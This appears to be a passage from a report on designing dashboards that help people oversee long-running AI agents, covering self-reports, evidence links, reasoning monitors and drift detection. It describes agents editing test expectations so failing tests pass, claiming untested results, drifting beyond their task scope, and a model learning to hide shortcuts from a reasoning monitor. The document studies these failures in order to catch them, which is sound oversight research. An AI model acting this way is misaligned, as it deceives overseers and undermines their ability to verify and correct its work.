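Seeing the full reasoning made people more likely to accept correct answers but no better at rejecting wrong ones. Overall accuracy was 60.4% both with the full reasoning and with the two-sided arguments, and d′ was between 0.5 and 0.6 for each. These figures don't quite support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided arguments truly helped people tell right from wrong. The difference was that people who read both sides used a stricter criterion for accepting an answer.

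An AI's reasoning can persuade people even when they know the AI lacks a crucial fact. In an experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people who knew this agreed with the AI 77% of the time when they saw only its answer and about 81% when they also saw its reasoning, whether brief or long. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who agreed with a model's answer tended to trust it and to miss flaws in the accompanying reasoning. An overseer may therefore do better to look at the evidence for a result before reading the agent's argument for it.

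### Assumptions, dead ends and missing information

A list of actions doesn't show what the agent failed to do. In the aquarium task, the important fact was that the agent had not found a child's price. The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the cost, and only two participants noticed. An explicit list of assumptions lets readers object to such choices. For example, a reader who knows nothing about the run can still see that "Used an estimated child's price" is suspicious.

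Participants in the design study praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. They also wanted to know when the agent had looked for something and not found it, and which other routes it could have taken. One ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other layouts made the result seem certain. But nobody has tested these additions separately, and the interface in the third study included assumptions but did not help people catch more errors. A short list can also mislead. Some participants took an empty list of assumptions as a sign that the overview was incomplete, but a less careful reader might find it reassuring.

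Dead ends are harder to place in the layout. HANSEL drops abandoned searches because they don't support the final answer, and Zhang and colleagues found that readers finish sooner without them. But if an agent tried three official sources for a price, failed each time and took the price from a forum, those failures are the best reason to doubt it. A display could collapse them into a single line, such as "three official sources gave no price", that expands to show the attempts.

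HANSEL does make it very clear when an agent answers without consulting a source. One agent was asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia and answered from its general knowledge, without opening a relevant page. HANSEL had no evidence pages to show, so its display was empty, whereas a list of steps would still have made it look as if the agent had researched the answer.

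### Errors near the end of the list

The order of a transcript may also affect what reviewers catch. The best evidence comes from code review, where most tools list changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 106 developers a five-file change with one defect in the first file and another in the last. About half the developers saw those two files swapped.

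One defect was a discount rule that left out customers at level two, contrary to the comment above it. Of the 56 developers who saw the file containing it first, 34 (61%) found the defect, compared with 18 of the 50 (36%) who saw that file last. The paper reports this as 64% lower odds, where odds are the number who found the defect divided by the number who didn't (34/22 for first, 18/32 for last). The share who found it was about 41% lower.

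The other defect was a missing "break", a command that stops a program from running on into the next case. Developers found it 52% of the time in the first file and 43% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that experienced programmers recognise a missing break as a familiar pattern, whereas finding the discount error requires comparing the code with its description. If that is right, a late position in the transcript should make drift harder to notice to a greater extent than it does a sudden fault, because noticing drift also requires comparing the text with something written elsewhere.

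Developers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Nearly three quarters of them said a file's position had not affected whether they found the discount error, so a manager would learn little by asking reviewers whether they read to the end with equal care.

The effect of file order on quality looks much smaller in everyday projects. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 sets of changes on GitHub. Among files that developers soon modified again, the share involved in a bug fix rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in thirtieth, but the correlation with position was only 0.02. A later bug fix is also a rough sign that the earlier review missed something. Files did get less attention in larger changes. Each extra file cut the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%, so eight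 more files would roughly halve them.

No one has repeated these experiments with agent transcripts, but chronological order is poorly suited to finding drift. The reader starts with the early hours, when the agent is most likely to be on task, and reaches the payments rewrite when they are least inclined to study it. An auditor could start with the final changes and work back to the reasons for them. A team with two reviewers could have one start in hour one and the other in hour four.

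The display can reorder whole episodes but should keep the steps inside each one in sequence, because some participants found the citation layout hard to follow when it presented steps out of order. Rahman and colleagues also suggest marking which files a reviewer has opened. The same marks on a transcript would reveal if nobody had opened hour five, for example, but not whether a reviewer who opened it had understood it.

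### Grouping the work of several agents by goal

When a run involves several agents, a single chronological list mixes their steps together. Zhou (2025), in *OrchVis*, proposes arranging the display by the user's goals instead. For a trip to San Francisco, the top level shows the flight, the hotel and the itinerary. The user can correct these goals before work starts, and the agents' individual steps stay hidden until the user opens them. If the outbound flight clashes with an evening show, the software flags both goals and offers ways to resolve the conflict.

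The software scores progress on a goal as

S = (hard constraints met / all hard constraints) + λ × (soft constraints met / all soft constraints)

where hard constraints are compulsory, soft ones are preferences, and λ sets how much the preferences count. The score alone could mislead. With four hard constraints and λ = 0.5, a run that breaks one of them but satisfies every preference scores 1.25, while a run that meets all four and no preferences scores 1. OrchVis reports a separate yes-or-no result for each goal as well, and that is the one an overseer should see first.

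Zhou has not tested OrchVis on users and lists user studies as future work. The design assumes that people only need to see how agents reached a goal when the result looks wrong. This reduces reading, but it would have hidden the fruit-fly analysis in which one animal's data happened to give an acceptable average.

### The billing run in two layouts

Here is part of the billing run as a list of steps, with invented times measured from the start.

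| Time | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3:40 | Run the invoice tests | 2 fail, each by one cent |
| 3:44 | Read the new database's rounding rule | It differs from the old rule |
| 3:47 | Edit the expected totals in both tests | Saved |
| 3:48 | Run both tests again | 2 pass |
| 4:10 | Begin editing the payments service | 9 files changed by 4:55 |
| 5:40 | Run the quick tests | 60 pass |

The most noticeable error is the edit at 3:47, between the failure and the pass. Nothing in the list shows that the agent never ran the full test suite, because the list only has rows for steps the agent took.

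A specification layout of the same hours starts from the engineer's instruction. This version relies on the agent's account, as the hand-made checklists did.

| Requirement | Evidence in these hours | Assumed or not found |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices exactly as before | Invoice tests pass | Assumed: the new rounding is acceptable |
| Change only what the move requires | None for the payments edits | Assumed: payments code should match billing code |
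| Run the full test suite | Quick tests pass | Not found: any run of the full suite |

Now the missing test run is obvious, and so is the lack of any reason for the payments work, but the edits to the tests are hard to notice. "Invoice tests pass" is true, but a green check mark beside it would make the broken requirement look like the safest of the three. The assumption about rounding is a clue, but only for a reader who asks whether "exactly" allows a difference of one cent.

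Linking the two layouts would help if the link opened the right part of the transcript. If clicking "Invoice tests pass" opened only the successful run at 3:48, the engineer would see a pass and move on. The link should open the whole episode from 3:40, starting with the failure.

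## What an agent's own account leaves out

The engineer can click "Invoice tests pass" only because the agent mentioned the invoice tests. Agents leave most of their actions out of their final messages, and an overseer who starts from the message may never look for the rest. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much agents omit by comparing the plans, action logs and self-reports in their 5,851 coding sessions.

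### Four measures of a self-report

Planned steps, tool calls and claims were first sorted into six types: reading, writing, running a command, using the network, organising tasks, and everything else. This turned each record into a sequence of types that could be compared with the others.

Suppose an agent plans to read a date function, edit it and run the tests. It then makes eight tool calls (read, write, read, write, read, write, read, read) and reports, "I corrected the date function. All tests pass." The plan P is read, write, run; the log L is the eight calls; and the report R is write, run. In the table below, *p*, *l* and *r* are the numbers of steps in each, and LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two records share in the same order, even if other steps come between them.

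| Measure | What it captures | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | How far the work departed from the plan | 1 − LCS(P, L) / *p* | 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 |
| Omission | Share of actions that no claim refers to | 1 − (actions matched by a claim) / *l* | 1 − 1/8 = 0.88 |
| Recoverability | How well a reader of the report alone can rebuild the log | 2 × (actions listed correctly) / (actions listed + *l*) | 2 × 1 / (2 + 8) = 0.20 |
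| Repair | Whether the report fits the plan better than the log | LCS(R, P) / *r* − LCS(R, L) / *r* | 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.50 |

Repair is positive here because the report includes the test run that the agent planned and never carried out.

In the real sessions, self-reports referred to an average of 9.4% of the actions. A language model given only the report averaged 0.20 for recoverability, which the researchers describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

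In 38.7% of sessions, the agent's report resembled its plan more than the log, giving a positive repair score. The median score was zero. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble that plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55 between divergence and repair).

Part of that pattern follows from how repair is calculated. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so repair can't be positive. As the log diverges further from the plan, repair can go higher. Controlling for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed the result, but it doesn't remove this effect. Recalculating repair with reports shuffled between sessions would show how much of the pattern comes from what the agents wrote.

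Divergence did not predict whether a developer later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). This doesn't show that drift is harmless. The measure counts edits to the payments service and the billing service alike as "writing", so a run could stray into the wrong service and still score zero. Later changes are also an imperfect measure of code quality, because developers sometimes change good code and leave bad code alone.

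### Why a short report can still be a good one

The 9.4% figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with the median four claims can be matched to at most 7% of a log with the median 59 actions, even if one of the claims is "I updated all 40 files". A reader who listed four of the 59 actions perfectly would score 0.13 for recoverability. A report that covered every action would be as long as the log, and most of it would describe opening files.

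*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's report tells an overseer what they need to know. It used 37 programming tasks in which agents were told to investigate a bug, fix it, test the fix and assess the remaining risks. At each stage, a language model turned facts from the run into questions, such as which test scripts the agent had written and what each did. Another model call then tried to answer the 4,799 usable questions from different records.

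| What the reader had | Score on the questions |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full context of the run | 92.7% |

The agents themselves scored 93.6% when asked directly, so most of the missing information was available on request, but an overseer has to know what to ask. In one run, the agent had found that some users might get a server error after changing their password and returning on another device. Its progress reports didn't explain this, so an overseer reading them would have had no reason to ask about it. A dashboard could send the agent a few standard questions at the end of every run, such as which checks failed and which it skipped, though the answers would also be self-reports that need checking.

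Two annotators in Xu and colleagues' study estimated that more than half of the missing information concerned things the reports mentioned in too little detail. Adding only a mention of the missing fact made no detectable difference. When the researchers had a model rewrite the reports from the full context at about the same length, scores rose by about eight points, so reports could be more informative without getting longer. All the readers were language models, and some questions were about details a supervisor wouldn't need. But the gap was still 36 points on the questions that two models both judged relevant to supervision.

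### "All tests pass"

An inaccurate report is worse than an incomplete one. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the agent wrote "All tests pass" in its closing message. The log contained twelve actions, all of them either reads or text searches through the test files, and the agent had never run a test. Another agent reported pushing its changes to the shared repository when it had only displayed a summary of them.

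The researchers don't estimate how common this is. Their language-model judge marked 35.3% of all claims as unsupported, but it missed most of the unsupported claims in their hand-coded sample, so they suspect the true rate is higher. The hand-coded sample doesn't give a better estimate, because the researchers chose its claims to cover the judge's different verdicts and took them only from claims that simple matching rules had failed to place.

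*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same collection of sessions, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports (37%). One author compared the reports with the records of the work, and another verified the labels.

They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after a real check that proved something narrower:

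- An agent filtered the output of a code checker down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." That line meant only that the checker had run, and there was a formatting error.
- An agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the program it belonged to, then assured the user that it would start normally. It hung on the next attempt.
- An agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health check had tested the previous version.

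Sorting out one of these disputed reports took a median of three more user messages and about six minutes of recorded agent time.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend treating claims about actions differently from claims about outcomes. "I edited the date function" can link to the edit. "The bug is fixed" should link to whatever check established it, and the display should mark the claim if the log has no such check. In the billing run, the links might work like this:

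| Claim in the closing message | What the link opens | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Billing now runs on the new database | The comparison of past invoices | 37 of 1,000 differ |
| Tests pass | The last test run and any earlier edits to those tests | 60 of 400 ran, 2 of them after the agent changed the expected totals |
| Small consistency improvements | The changed files | 9 payments files, with no requirement behind them |

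The agent's changes to the accounts service are missing from this table because the closing message didn't mention them. A second list could show actions that no claim covers, but it would contain about nine tenths of the log unless the designer restricted it, for example to commands that are hard to undo and edits outside the agreed folder. Hard-to-undo commands made up 0.3% of all actions in the 5,851 sessions, an average of about one every five sessions.

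Several systems from 2026 build such links. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) turns a transcript into a graph that connects claims to the actions, files and checks behind them. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes storing each scientific claim as a record with its own status. If an agent reports a 4.2-point accuracy gain but the experiment log shows less, a reviewer can find the claim by listing those marked "contradicted", without reading the model's messages.

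A citation can be relevant to a claim without supporting it, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out. *TRACER* (2026), which tests models on tying each sentence to a tool result, lists cases where removing the cited evidence doesn't change what the model writes. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), software first rejects any claim that lacks a usable pointer to its source. Claims that need interpretation then go to a separate model call, which receives the claim and the source but not the investigating agent's conversation. This should make it harder for a persuasive explanation to influence the verdict.

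Evidence can also go out of date. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research workspace, records a fingerprint of every file an agent reads or writes, labels files as current, stale or unverified, and flags a citation if the cited file has since changed. A coding dashboard could do the same with test results, turning a pass grey as soon as the agent edits the code that the test covers.

### How accurate automatic links are

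HANSEL, a tool that links a web agent's answer to the pages behind it, found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered evidence. About one in five of the pages it selected was not evidence. Zhang and colleagues also checked the passages it highlighted and judged 84% valid. In some of the others, the model had treated its own reasoning as text from the page.

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check each claim in a report against the transcript, guided by the kinds of error they had found. They compared it with the same model given a one-sentence request to look for unfaithful claims. The table also includes the earlier judge's scores on the 99 hand-coded claims. The d′ values for the two newer checkers are calculated from the published rates.

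| Checker | Bad claims flagged | Sound claims flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's judge | 41% | 19% | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra with a simple request | 60% | 4% | 2.0 |
| FaithDetector | 87% | 2% | 3.1 |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the other two, because it covers only claims that simple rules couldn't settle, and the researchers used a different standard of support. The other two rows cover the same 2,356 claims, and the more detailed method clearly helped. About a fifth of those claims were bad. At that rate, in a batch of 100 claims, FaithDetector would catch about 17 of the 20 bad ones and raise two false alarms, which is good enough to decide what an overseer reads first.

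The detector is not accurate enough to justify a green check mark on every claim it leaves unflagged, because about three of those 81 claims would be bad and nobody would reread them. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, and they have not yet tested whether its flags improve people's decisions.

### Reasoning text as evidence

Many displays also show the text a model writes while it works, which can reveal things its actions don't. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, had one model read another's reasoning to catch reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In the billing run, an overseer who read "the tests are off by a cent, so I'll change the expected totals" would understand the edit at once.

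Training can make an agent's written reasoning a less reliable account of what it did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

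If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the true number also rose by 26%, mentioned shortcuts would fall from 89 to 80 and silent ones would rise from 11 to 46. A dashboard that counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would show improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts. Google's run was small and separate from any production model, so the percentages don't show how often released models take shortcuts silently.

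Reasoning text may be least helpful for checking an agent's closing message. *why do models task game*, a 2026 study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that when models misrepresented their work, their reasoning often contained no plan to do so. A typical line was "Let me summarize what I've done." An overseer who searched the reasoning for signs of deception would find nothing here, but could still catch the false claim by comparing it with the log.

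If an agent's written reasoning mentions a shortcut, a reviewer has good reason to inspect the actions around it, but the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that the agent took none. A display should therefore label the reasoning as the agent's own text and leave passages without suspicious wording unmarked rather than colour them green. The text may also omit part of the reasoning process. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch story on reports that OpenAI's Astra model does some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of written steps. A display of the text could not show that reasoning, but the harness would still record every tool call that resulted from it.

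## How to make slow drift visible

An agent can report its work accurately and still drift, so checking its claims against the action log is not enough to catch it. The edits to the payments service in hour five were real, and the agent gave a reason for them. To recognise them as drift, the overseer has to notice how far the work has moved since hour one. People often miss gradual change even in a picture they are watching closely.

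### Gradual changes in plain view

Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed people photographs in which one thing changed over 12 seconds. In one experiment an object, such as a chimney on a house, faded in or out, and in the other something changed colour. Viewers knew a change was coming, searched for it, and clicked where they thought it had happened. Other groups saw the first and last versions with a brief blank screen in between, or saw a single version and guessed what might change.

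| How the change happened | Objects found | Colour changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly | 97% | 92% |
| During a quarter-second blank | 57% | 41% |
| Gradually, over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| Not shown (guessing) | 16% | 20% |

Halfway through a fade, an object is transparent, which looks wrong and may reveal the change. A colour halfway between two others looks normal, and viewers missed more than two thirds of the colour changes. Larger changes were no easier to find than smaller ones. Drift is more like the colour change, because each stage looks like ordinary work.

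People who saw only the first and last pictures found more colour changes than people who watched throughout, although each group had just 12 people and the difference was barely significant. Simons and colleagues suspect that viewers of the gradual version expected any change to catch their eye, so they didn't try to remember how the picture had started. In a pilot study, one woman looked closely at the opening image, closed her eyes until the film ended and then looked for differences.

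If the dashboard keeps the opening state, an overseer can compare it with the current one. *Memory representations during slow change blindness* makes the general point that comparing the states before and after a change should readily reveal it, even to someone who missed it happening. Reducing the activity in a busy live feed may help less. *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* describes videos that each contained one slow change and one to three quick ones. Viewers noticed the slow change about as often regardless of the number of quick ones, but with only 11 videos, the study could have missed a modest effect.

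These detection rates are for pictures. They don't apply to transcripts, because reading a transcript depends more on memory and judgement than on visual attention. The advice to compare the end with the beginning should still apply, because it doesn't depend on what the overseer is looking at.

### Trend displays

Anaesthetists and plant operators watch for slow changes, and their displays often plot recent values over time. *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology* notes that these trends often warn of trouble before a reading reaches its alarm limit.

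Kennedy, Merry and colleagues (2009) measured how quickly anaesthetists noticed changes in simulated patient data. They were faster with a graph of past values than with a table of numbers, but no more accurate. The difference in speed disappeared when the graph and the table held the same number of data points, so the graph's advantage may have come from showing more history. Adding variables or flattening the vertical axis slowed people down, and a dashboard with twenty tiny trend lines would do both.

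Some displays also calculate the trend for the viewer. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes an experiment by Tappan and colleagues, who added a triangle between each waveform and its number to show how the value was moving. The 22 anaesthetists in the experiment noticed changes about 14 seconds sooner with the triangle and missed slightly fewer of them. *Comparing Rate-of-Change Cues in Trend Displays for a Process Control System* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2011) found that students in a process-control simulation did better when the display showed the rate of change explicitly, especially as a line.

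*Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016) tested a change log, a table beside a radar screen that listed every change an aircraft made. When spotting changes was the only task, participants with the log missed far fewer changes and responded faster. When participants also had to classify aircraft and defend a ship, the log did not help. They missed 14.9% of critical changes with the log and 13.2% without it. With the log, they also found the work more demanding and let more attackers hit the ship. They spent only about 2% of their time looking at it.

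Three quarters of the changes in that log were unimportant, which probably made it less useful. An engineer who is writing code while an agent runs is in the busier condition, so a list of every change might make their oversight worse. One short alert when the distance from the baseline becomes large may work better, but Vallières and colleagues did not test this.

### Choosing what to compare with

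An alarm that compares each window of an agent's actions only with the previous window can miss steady drift, because each change is small and random variation makes it harder to detect. Suppose each window contains 50 consecutive actions, and the share that falls outside the agent's task starts at 5% and rises by half a percentage point per window. At a true share of 5%, the measured share varies by about 3 percentage points from chance alone, which is enough to hide the change from one window to the next. After 12 windows, however, the true share is 6 points above where it began.

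A moving average doesn't solve the problem, because it rises with the drift. Many monitoring tools flag a value when it is unusual compared with the average of, say, the last ten windows. With the same steady rise, the current value would always be 2.75 points above that average, so the tool would soon treat each new level of drift as normal.

A fixed baseline avoids this. The original instruction is the best source for one when it sets a limit that software can check, such as "no changes outside the billing folder". The agent's early behaviour is easier to measure but more likely to mislead, since most agents read files first and edit them later, so a chart of edits per hour would rise even in a good run. Earlier runs of the same kind of task allow for these stages, provided that the team has enough of them and the agent hasn't changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language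 Models* (2026) warns that fixed baselines may not work for agents that learn or whose inputs change in response to their actions.

### Tests of goal drift in agents

Researchers have measured drift in agents by giving them a goal and then exposing them to competing ones. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them, for example, to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agents received news stories and stakeholder emails that favoured profit instead, though none of these messages instructed them to change their goal.

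The score compares each run with a baseline run in which nobody applied pressure:

drift = share of budget spent on the goal in the baseline run − same share in the test run

An agent that puts 80% of its budget into suitable companies in the baseline run and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. Given a plain statement of their goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. Telling the models that the goal was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

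In a harder version, Arike and colleagues told agents to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase, the more agents drifted afterwards, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which held to its goal almost perfectly even after 64 quarters. Agents were generally worse at selling unsuitable shares they already held than at avoiding new ones. The researchers suspected that agents were copying the pattern of their earlier actions, though they call the evidence for this only suggestive. Drift mostly fell when they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, so distance from the instruction was probably not the main cause.

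Newer models do much better on the basic test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran it on models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 quarters of pressure, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted beyond minor fluctuations. Each model then continued for ten quarters from the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning and Qwen3-235B usually kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. In the longest test with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered.

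Agents recovered more easily in a second simulation, where they sorted patients in an emergency room. The researchers think this may be because the choices there were simpler. In both simulations, the agent chose between two opposed goals and the right action was fairly clear. The billing agent, however, had to decide whether a shared date function was part of its job.

The tests are also short. The ones Arike and colleagues ran reached a little over 100,000 tokens, less than 1% of the 13 million in the research run that Pilditch and colleagues examined. Labs have released much stronger models since then, so an overseer can't infer from these scores how often a current agent will drift in a day's work. Inherited drift still deserves attention because long runs include many handovers, in which an agent resumes from its own notes or another agent's.

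### What to plot, and how it can mislead

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal, often through actions that are locally reasonable. In the billing run, the subgoal was consistency between services. Software can't directly measure how much a subgoal dominates, but it can count some of the effects.

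| What to plot | Possible sign of drift | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed outside the agreed scope | The number keeps rising | A necessary edit counts the same as a needless one, and rewritten tests inside the billing folder don't count at all |
| Permissions used | The agent starts using kinds of access it didn't need before | A broad rule, such as one allowing any Python program, makes very different actions look alike |
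| Requirements dropped | A requirement disappears from the agent's plan or notes | The agent may repeat a requirement in every plan and still ignore it |
| Assumptions added | The list grows | A careful agent lists more assumptions than a careless one |
| Wording compared with the instruction | The agent's text becomes less similar | The vocabulary changes when the agent moves from planning to testing |

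A designer also has to choose between a running total and the current state. Arike and colleagues added up investments over the whole run, while Menon and colleagues scored what the agent held at each moment, so an agent's score could return to zero. If the billing agent reversed its nine payments edits, the number of files that differ from the start would fall from 15 to six, but a running total of edits would go up. The engineer can see from the current state what they would be accepting, and from the total that the agent strayed and came back, which is a reason to look at what else it did in that hour.

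Charts of new actions don't show what an agent has failed to do. Several of the models that Menon and colleagues tested put each new budget into the right companies but never sold the wrong ones they already owned, so their recent actions would have looked fine on a chart. The billing agent's failure to run the full test suite is the same kind of omission.

The quality of an agent's writing is a poor indicator of drift to plot. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three older models on tracking budgets, stock and similar records through 100-turn dialogues. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, though the difficulty stayed constant. The logical coherence of their answers fell far less, and the similarity between repeated answers rose. A model that has settled on a wrong figure can reason from it consistently, so a panel showing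 steady, coherent text would have reassured an overseer even when most answers were wrong.

### The cumulative-sum chart

Factories can catch slow changes with a cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. An ordinary control chart uses only the current measurement, which works well for large, sudden changes. A cumulative-sum chart also uses the earlier measurements and gives them equal weight, as JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* explains, so small deviations in the same direction can accumulate and trigger an alarm.

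For an agent, the chart could follow the percentage of actions outside the task:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − baseline − k)

Here x(t) is the percentage in window *t*, and S starts at zero. S grows only when x(t) is above the baseline by more than the allowance, *k*, and shrinks when x(t) is lower. S can't go below zero, so a long stretch of good behaviour doesn't hide later drift. An alarm sounds when S passes a limit, *h*.

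In this invented example, 5% of an agent's actions are normally out of scope, and that share then rises by half a percentage point per window. The settings are k = 2 and h = 12.

| Window | Out of scope | Amount above 7% | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 7.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 8.0% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 8.5% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 9.0% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 9.5% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
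| 10 | 10.0% | 3.0 | 10.5 |
| 11 | 10.5% | 3.5 | 14.0 |

The alarm sounds at window 11, when 10.5% of the actions are out of scope. An alarm with a fixed limit of 20% would not sound until window 30. The overseer can also use the chart to choose where to start reading the transcript. S was last at zero in window 4, so that is a reasonable starting point, though in this case the drift had begun slightly earlier.

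Lowering the fixed limit to 10.5% would trigger an alarm at the same moment as the cumulative-sum chart in this simplified example, but it would cause more false alarms in real data, where percentages vary by chance. With 50 actions per window and no drift, about one window in 26 would exceed the lowered limit. The cumulative-sum chart's false alarms would be hundreds of windows apart, because one bad window is rarely enough to trigger it. These estimates assume that each action is independent of the last. Agents tend to make related edits in bursts, so actual false alarms would be more common.

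The chart needs a lot of data. Eleven windows of 50 actions make 550 actions, about as many as the main agent took in the whole research run that Pilditch and colleagues described. Windows of 20 actions would give an earlier reading, but a single out-of-scope action would move the percentage by five points, and false alarms would come about every 34 windows. Because of the allowance, S would also stay at zero indefinitely if out-of-scope work rose to 7% and remained there. The billing run doesn't need the chart, because its limit is zero files outside one folder and a plain count shows the first breach in hour two.

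*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applied the same formula to agents. The software learned from healthy runs to predict each next step, then added up how far the real steps departed from its predictions. Dubey added them up because slow drift keeps every step predictable from the one before. In four of the five collections of runs that contained planted goal drift, the software caught 66% to 86% of the cases. Across all types of planted failure, it beat a method that judged each step alone by 9 percentage points when the run ended within three steps of the failure, and by 40 points when the run continued for at least nine steps after it.

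In the example of planted drift that Dubey shows, the alarm went off after one step, so at least some of the planted drift was abrupt. The detection rates may therefore be too optimistic for drift that takes hours. Alarm settings tuned on one model also raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs when Dubey used them on another model doing matched tasks. Retuning the software on the new model restored its ability to rank failing runs above healthy ones. A team that switches its agent to a new model would have to collect healthy runs and set *h* again.

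Şenol got worse results when applying cumulative sums and four other standard detectors to measures such as coherence. None of the detectors gave a reliable early warning across models. A cumulative sum isn't informative if the underlying measure barely responds to the problem, and a single dialogue of 100 turns was only long enough to reveal very large drops.

### Changes the user approved

If the engineer approves the edit to the date function in hour two, the dashboard should stop counting it as a breach. Resetting the baseline to the current state is the simplest way to do this, but it can be a serious mistake. In the worked case, an overseer who reset the baseline at window 9 would delay the alarm from window 11 to window 20, when 15% of actions are out of scope. If they reset it every ten windows, the alarm would never sound.

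When an engineer approves a departure from the original instruction, it is safer to record the approval as an exception with its own limits, such as "the date function may change, for billing dates only", and to leave the original baseline unchanged. The dashboard can then show how far the work has moved from the original instruction and which part of that change the engineer has approved. This matters because overseers can drift too. Someone who approves ten small extensions, each sensible in light of the last, may end up with a project they would have refused at the start.

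### Context lost in compression

The harness compacted the agent's context eight times in the research run, and the instruction could change in each new summary. If the engineer's "exactly as before" becomes "keep invoices correct" in a summary, the agent continues with a looser instruction, and its later steps will look consistent with that instruction. Chen's *Governance decay* (2026), cited in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), is about compaction that silently erases safety constraints.

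Compression can help an agent when the summary is correct. In Şenol's dialogues, models that saw only a short, correct summary of the current state and the latest message were 52 to 59 percentage points more accurate than models that saw the full history. But the summaries were written by a program with access to the right answers, which an ordinary harness doesn't have. The result still supports Şenol's advice to keep the state of the task outside the transcript.

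The dashboard should store the original instruction where neither the agent nor the harness can rewrite it. It should also mark every compaction on the time axis and show the summary's version of each requirement beside the original wording. The overseer would then have a few lines to compare at each mark and could correct the summary before the agent acts on it.

### Drift in meaning

Some drift doesn't affect any of the counts. The billing agent could keep mentioning unchanged invoices in every plan while treating "exactly" as "to within a cent". It would touch no new files and need no new permissions.

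*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes tracking the agent's written reasoning for a large, lasting shift in its content. The paper treats such a shift as grounds for a review, and says the method can't certify that the agent's hidden reasoning is unchanged. The measure would also miss shifts that barely change the wording, such as from "the totals match" to "the totals match after rounding."

Language models can compare the meaning of two passages. In Dubey's tests, a model acting as a judge caught all of the planted goal drift in its sample, but only 18% of the cases in which the agent had received corrupted information. Planted drift is probably easier to recognise than a gradual change in what "exactly" means, so somebody still has to read the agent's interpretation of requirements like this one.

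### The goal beside the current work

A dashboard can make drift easier to see by periodically showing the goal next to what the agent is doing now. It should show the goal in its original words, since a paraphrase could drift as well. The goal could appear every hour, or at times when the overseer has a reason to read it, such as after each compaction, before each approval, or whenever the cumulative sum raises an alarm.

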